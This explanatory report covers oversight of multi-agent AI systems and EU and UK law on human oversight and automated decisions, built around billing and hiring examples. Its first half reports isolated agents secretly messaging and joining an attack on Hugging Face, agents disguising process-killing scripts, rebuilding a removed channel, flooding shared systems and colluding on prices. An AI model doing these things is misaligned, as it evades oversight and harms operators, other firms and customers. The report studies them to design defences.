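Agents may also coordinate without being asked. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents had risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Anyone who looked only at such an agent's score would have seen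 a poor performance and missed its contribution to the attack.

Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it, which resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments. But Anderson points out that agents would probably have found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuading. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests, so we can't tell from this incident whether a monitor reading one transcript at a time would have flagged the behavior.

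To catch such cases, a deployer has to link the agents' records to each other, as well as the steps within each record. The helpers' steps and messages should include the number of the developer's original job, and at least one monitor should read them together. That monitor needs access to every channel the agents can use, including file names and shared code, which is difficult when agents can invent new channels.

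### Limits for the whole group

One proposed safeguard is to let an agent delegate only permissions it already has. If the lead agent can read the invoicing code and edit a private copy, it can give a helper either permission or both, but it can't give access to the live database because it has none. Software has to enforce this by comparing each grant with the lead's own permissions.

This works for access but not for quantities. Suppose the lead may spend $2,000 on cloud computing and gives each of three helpers the same limit. No helper has more authority than the lead, yet together they can spend $6,000. The software must either divide the $2,000 or charge all the helpers' spending to one account. Limits on rates have the same problem. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system with limited capacity and flooded it by checking for openings up to 30 times a second. One run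 produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. A limit on each agent would help only until the lead started more agents, so the limit has to apply to the group.

Helpers with narrow permissions can also cause harm together that none could cause alone. One helper might be able to read customers' records but not reach the internet, while another can reach the internet but not the records. If the first can send files to the second, the records can leak.

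Luo and Leon-Garcia propose handling such cases at the level of the whole application. Their specification covers human checkpoints as well as which agents may interact and how the group may change during a run. The enforcing software applies these rules even when one agent delegates to another. Their prototype of selected mechanisms shows that software can enforce such rules, but not that deployers will write the right ones or that the approach reduces harm in practice.

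Somebody also has to be answerable for the whole chain. Otherwise, the developer may assume the team that set up the testing agent has thought about the live database, while that team assumes she has. That person needs to see the joined record and have the authority to change any agent's permissions.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments put an agent in charge rather than a human who was answerable for what the group did. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that naming a team leader and stating priorities clearly improved results when agents shared a budget. But when Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, appointing one of them chief executive didn't make much difference.

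### Stopping every agent

The developer can stop a single agent directly, but if she stops the lead agent of a team, its three helpers might keep working on its last instructions. The design of Anthropic's 1,000-agent team would make stopping easier, because each agent could reach the outside only through a gateway, which also passed its requests to the AI model. Closing that gateway would cut off all 1,000 agents from the model at once. Commands already running in a sandbox could continue, but they couldn't reach anything outside it.

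Stopping agents is harder if they have left programs running elsewhere. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents had to convert the same software to three different programming languages, and none initially knew about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the other agents' processes, and disguised those scripts as ordinary system tools. Ending an agent's session wouldn't necessarily end these scripts. Operators therefore have to shut down the agents, cancel their credentials, and shut down the machines or accounts they used.

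Agents can also rebuild what someone has removed. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later re-established it. Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can be uncorrectable even when each agent in it is correctable.

A sudden stop can itself cause problems. If one billing helper has changed the format of the invoice table and another hasn't yet updated the code that reads it, stopping both may leave invoicing broken. This is a good reason to keep the team on a private copy of the system until release, so that a half-finished job can be thrown away. Deployers should also practise the stop on a harmless job and then check for anything still running.

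### When the agents belong to different organisations

The sections above assume that someone could, in principle, see the whole run. Suppose that after the billing fix is finished, the company's agent asks an agent at its payment provider to refund 14 customers. The connection times out, so the company's agent sends the request again. The provider's agent treats the second message as a new request and issues 28 refunds. The company's log shows one set of refunds and a retry, while the provider's log shows two valid requests. Both agents followed their rules, and neither overseer can see the mistake without the other's records.

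The developer can't set permissions for the provider's agent, but she can limit what her own agent may send and require a unique reference number for each refund. If the provider refuses to pay the same reference twice, the retry does no harm. The two companies can also compare totals at the end of the day. Businesses have long used these precautions with each other, and they work without either side reading the other's traces.

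Even honest agents with different users may coordinate badly. Paliskara and colleagues built four simulated settings in which people shared something, such as the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Requiring agents to read their messages before ordering fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did.

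When goals conflict outright, somebody has to decide whose instructions take priority. In the experiment with three programming languages, 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Asking a human works within one company, where the three users probably have a common manager. Separate companies may have no such person, so they would have to agree beforehand who decides and who can halt the work.

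Agents sometimes cooperate when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic set up a market in which three to eight agents acted as rival sellers, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny without the channel, by reading the public listings. Each seller's overseer would see an agent charging a profitable price, as instructed. Only someone comparing prices across the whole market would have reason to suspect collusion.

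## What does the law require, and who answers for harm?

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates an AI system as a whole, requiring that people be able to supervise it, while data protection law in the EU and the UK gives individuals rights over each decision that affects them. This difference determines whether a manager can approve a policy once and leave an agent to apply it. Singapore's framework, which recommends checkpoints for high-stakes steps, is voluntary.

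The billing fix is a poor test of these laws because the agent makes no decisions about people. Suppose instead that a delivery company wants to hire 50 drivers and receives 2,000 applications. A manager approves a written policy on licences, experience and driving records. An agent then reads each application, checks the licence against a public register, scores the applicant and sends an email. It rejects 1,600 people without anyone at the company looking at their applications first.

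### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety-related products and systems for listed sensitive uses. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the hiring agent almost certainly falls under these rules. The billing agent probably doesn't, even though one of its steps could corrupt customers' records.

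Article 14 of the Act sets out the oversight requirement. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The person overseeing the system must be able to:

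- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every output. The manager must be able to overrule any of the 1,600 rejections, but she doesn't have to examine them all. Approving the policy isn't enough by itself, because if she has no way to see who was rejected or to withdraw a rejection, she lacks several of the abilities on the list.

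How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that suggests a shortlist to a recruiter may therefore need less oversight than one that sends rejections itself. The Act doesn't set numerical requirements, such as how many rejections the manager should sample.

One provision does attach oversight to each decision in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces through a camera at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses an agent to compare visitors' faces with a list of banned fans. The agent could run the search, but it would have to stop for these confirmations before cancelling anyone's ticket, whatever policy management had approved. Separate confirmation is important because a second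 checker who has seen the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption covers some of the cases where a second check would help most.

### Not in force yet

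Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to safety-related products.

A system already in service by then is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the delivery company starts using its hiring agent in November 2027, how long the agent stays exempt will depend on whether a new model or a new tool counts as a significant change. Providers update agents so often that the exemption may not last long.

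The EU AI Act has no special rules for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a general-purpose office agent is high-risk would depend on how its provider presents it. The agent would count as high-risk if the provider markets it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service forbidding use in recruitment wouldn't help a provider whose advertisements show the agent sorting CVs. The draft dates from May 2026, and even a final version wouldn't bind the courts.

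If the provider clearly rules out recruitment and the delivery company uses the agent for it anyway, the company may take on the provider's legal duties because it has changed the system's intended purpose. It would then have to make sure the agent has adequate records and controls, and a way to stop safely. A company that rents access to someone else's agent may be unable to do this.

### Can rules set in advance satisfy Article 14?

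Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, even of agents. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing actions or patterns can't achieve this alone, and that oversight also requires rules written beforehand, with escalation triggers.

They then match their own requirements to the abilities in Article 14. The manager can monitor the agent and notice anomalies if its records can be compared with her rules. She can interpret what the agent did if the rules preserve the reasons behind them. She can override the agent or stop it if she can revise the rules quickly and the system has tripwires and hand-offs.

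The match is incomplete because it leaves out automation bias, a serious omission given how often people in the experiments described earlier approved bad steps and accepted wrong results. A manager who wrote the policy herself may be especially inclined to trust decisions that seem to follow it. Article 14 also requires that people be able to act in a particular situation, and a general rule can't withdraw a rejection the agent has already sent. The argument therefore supports combining rules with a practical way to step in, as Baum and colleagues propose, but not relying on a signed policy alone.

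They leave open whether a high-risk deployment that doesn't meet their requirements would break Article 14, because that depends on the risks in each case.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that people can do everything Article 14 assumes they can. A switch that shuts an agent down after a certain event works only if somebody predicted the event. Rolling back an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist if the actions were irreversible. They also consider it naive to assume that a person can follow an agent's behaviour in real time.

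PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds, which supports the point about speed. But the hosting company later made such deletions reversible for 48 hours, which shows that a provider can sometimes create a safe state. The hiring agent could likewise hold its rejection emails for two days, and the manager could cancel all 1,600 by emptying a queue. Few applicants would mind the delay. Once the emails have gone out, she can apologise and reopen the applications, but some applicants may already have taken other jobs. The doubts are therefore strongest where an agent has to act immediately on something outside the deployer's control.

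Deployers' duties are another weak point. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use high-risk systems in line with the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this doesn't clearly oblige deployers to set up the oversight measures that providers must specify. They read the duty to monitor as little more than passive observation, with suspension if a risk appears. Baum and colleagues read the article more broadly and suggest that writing the agent's rules could be part of the deployer's duty.

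Which reading matters more will probably depend on the provider's instructions. If they require the deployer to hold rejections for 48 hours and check 50 a week, a deployer that does neither isn't following them. A regulator has little to enforce if the instructions only recommend "appropriate human oversight".

Providers may also lack the information they need to write good instructions. Many will build their products on another company's model, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't require model companies to disclose enough detail for hands-on oversight of agents. The maker of the hiring product can't warn the manager about a weakness in the model if nobody has told the maker about it.

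### When the law looks at each decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The law allows such decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

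Approving a policy doesn't count as human involvement in each decision made under it. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The hiring manager set the rules but never considered any of the 1,600 applicants. Her approval of the rules isn't enough even for one as simple as "no licence, no interview", because Article 22 has no exception for rules that are easy to apply.

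The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 extended Article 22 to scores that other people use. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score, and it gave her only a general account of its method. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 didn't apply to the score because the lender made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman couldn't use her rights against the agency, and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

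The judgment matters for an agent that scores applicants but formally leaves the decision to a recruiter. If she rejects almost everyone who scores below 60 without considering much else, the score may already be the decision. Frequent agreement with the scores doesn't prove this, because she might have reached the same conclusions on her own. Her employer would need evidence that she read the applications and sometimes changed the outcome.

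UK law moved further from EU law in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate personal characteristics such as performance at work. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

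In guidance written before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said meaningful involvement requires reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation against the other available information rather than routinely apply it. Reviewers also need the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. On this view, the manager who approved the hiring policy was not meaningfully involved in a particular rejection.

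The consequence in the UK is milder, however. The new law generally permits significant automated decisions if the company tells people about them and lets them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information. These conditions may apply if the agent lowers an applicant's score because she mentions a year off work with cancer.

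### Three ways to reject 1,600 drivers

The company could let the agent reject applicants on its own, have a recruiter quickly confirm the rejections, or have her consider each application. If she has four hours to confirm 1,600 rejections, she can spend nine seconds on each. Spending three minutes on each would take 80 hours.

| Arrangement | AI Act, from December 2027 | EU data protection law | UK data protection law |
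|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rejects people under an approved policy | Possible if people can monitor, override and stop it | Allowed only under an exception | Usually allowed with safeguards |
| A recruiter confirms each rejection in nine seconds | Weak evidence of effective oversight | Probably still solely automated | Probably not meaningful involvement |
| A recruiter considers each application and can overrule the agent | Good evidence of effective oversight | Outside Article 22 unless she relies heavily on the score | Probably meaningful involvement |

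The second arrangement is the worst trade-off because it takes half a day, probably doesn't change the legal position, and produces a record in which the recruiter appears to have decided everything.

The company may still be able to use the first arrangement in the EU. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer that receives an exceptionally high number of applications may need automated sifting to make a shortlist before offering a contract. Their example involves tens of thousands of applications, so 2,000 may be too few, particularly if the company can afford 80 hours of a recruiter's time. Consent is a doubtful alternative because applicants may feel they can't refuse.

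A right to human review helps only the people who use it. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 40 qualified drivers because it doesn't recognise their foreign licences, and each has a 5% chance of asking for a review. On average, two will ask and 38 will never learn about the mistake. But if the 40 act independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will ask. A reviewer who corrects only that application respects the applicant's rights but leaves the problem in place, so she should also check whether the same rule affected anyone else. Decision-level rights can therefore provide useful information for system-level oversight, though neither the GDPR nor the UK law depends on the company using them that way.

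### People who absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Uber's fatal crash in 2018 is a partial example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US accident investigators attributed the crash mainly to the driver, who had some power to prevent it but was looking at her phone instead of the road. They also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had not done enough to counter their tendency to stop paying attention to the automation, which made her lapse more likely.

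Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who use agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it acknowledged new risks but assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions. A permission request makes the user look responsible even if she can't tell what the agent has done. Mitchell and colleagues find that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users. Companies and guidelines tell them to check an agent's work but provide almost none of the tools they would need.

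The recruiter with nine seconds per application is in this position. If a rejected driver complains, the company can produce a record showing that the recruiter confirmed the rejection. The record won't show that she had no realistic way to notice the foreign licence, or that someone else chose the policy, the product and the four-hour limit.

### Owing an account without being at fault

The opposite worry is that nobody will be responsible. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*: the agent isn't a person who can be held to account, and the people around it neither controlled nor foresaw the particular action. Baum and colleagues try to close the gap without blaming people for things they couldn't have known. They distinguish four situations, which might look like this in the hiring example:

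| Situation | Hiring example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable rules, but harm occurs anyway | The public register wrongly shows a licence as expired for one day, and the agent rejects its holder | The manager owes an account, but isn't to blame |
| Careless rules, review or revision | The policy overlooks foreign licences, or nobody reads the results | The manager, who may also be to blame |
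| Failure of the provider's system | The manager writes that foreign licences must go to a recruiter, but the product ignores the rule | The provider |
| Several agents or several people in charge | A recruitment agency's agent filters applicants before the company's agent sees them | Baum and colleagues leave this open |

The second and third situations correspond to the four failure types described earlier. The person who set the rules is usually responsible for specification and inspection failures, and the provider for translation and compliance failures. The provider can also be responsible for an inspection failure if the product keeps no record that a person could realistically read.

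The first situation is the most controversial because Baum and colleagues hold that the manager must answer for the harm even though she did nothing wrong. They call this *strict moral answerability*. It means she owes the people affected an explanation and justification, but more is required for her to be blameworthy, which means deserving resentment or criticism. The rejected driver can ask why the company relied on the register and what the manager did to catch errors in it, and the manager is not to blame if her answer is good.

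This argument bases responsibility on a person's role. Someone who puts an agent in charge of hiring takes on a duty to guard against wrongful rejections, as a driver has a duty to guard against collisions. She fulfils that duty by writing the agent's rules, inspecting the results and revising the rules. If harm occurs, the question is therefore whether her rules and reviews were adequate for the role. She can't avoid that question by saying she never saw the application, because she delegated the work so that she wouldn't have to.

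The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. The manager had no such opportunity, because she couldn't have known about the error in the register. Baum and colleagues reply with a distinction from their co-author Maximilian Kiener, between the opportunity to prevent a particular harm at the time and an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. The manager couldn't have prevented this particular harm at the time, but she could have taken precautions against harms of its type when she set up the agent, and this is enough to make her answerable.

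The reply is persuasive for wrongful rejections, which any hiring manager should expect, but less so for broader types of harm. If the type is "anything bad the agent might do", the condition excludes almost nobody, because everyone who deploys an agent had some earlier opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues limit the type to harms that the person's role requires her to guard against, so whether she meets the condition depends heavily on how clearly an organisation has defined that role. Defining the role too broadly does little harm, however, because she owes only an explanation at this stage.

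She can justify the rejection by showing that the policy was right and the agent applied it properly. She can offer an excuse, conceding that the policy was flawed but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She can argue that the harm lay outside her role, or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these applies, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. The driver has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent did what it did.

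More than one person may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that making the provider more responsible need not make the manager less so. If the product failed to apply a rule about foreign licences, the provider has to explain why, and the manager may still have to explain why she chose a product that could fail in this way.

Their account deals with explanations and doesn't settle who should pay compensation. Under the GDPR, a person harmed by a breach can claim against the companies responsible for the data processing. If several are responsible for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and they then divide it among themselves. But this requires a breach, which the driver with the wrongly expired licence may be unable to show. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and don't require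 proof of fault. But they apply only to injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, not to a missed chance of a job. The driver may therefore be entitled to a good explanation but not to compensation.

### Objections

Baum and colleagues accept that rules and reviews can become a formality and create an illusion of control. They reply that their requirements make this problem easier to detect, because an outsider can compare the rules with the agent's actions, and that the manager remains answerable whatever paperwork she has. A regulator could test whether her control is real by picking ten rejected applicants and asking her which rule led to each rejection. But this depends on someone asking, and convincing paperwork may make that less likely.

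Two equally careful managers can also get different results through luck. Suppose they write the same policy and neither thinks of foreign licences. One receives no applications from drivers with foreign licences and the other receives 40, so only the second manager's agent harms anyone. Baum and colleagues argue that luck doesn't determine whether a manager is answerable for what her agent does, only how good an answer she can give. In practice, it also determines who has to answer, since nobody demands an explanation from a manager whose agent has harmed no one. Inspectors would reduce this unfairness by routinely questioning both managers before anything goes wrong.

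The most practical objection is that overseers may lack the time or authority to do the job. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is demanding for the person in charge, and that her employer may dictate much of what she can write into the rules. They also developed their account for a single person overseeing agents, and concede that it needs more work for institutions. This limitation is significant because the legal deployer of a hiring agent will usually be a company.

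Their own reasoning suggests part of the solution, which is to hold the manager who set the policy and the deadline answerable for them. If people are answerable because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, the recruiter isn't answerable for a policy she couldn't change or a deadline she didn't set. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure access to the records needed to investigate an incident, and that overseers have training, authority and enough time. Article 26 doesn't list time among the things overseers must have, so a company could name a well-trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the agent, give her nine seconds per application, and argue that it had complied.
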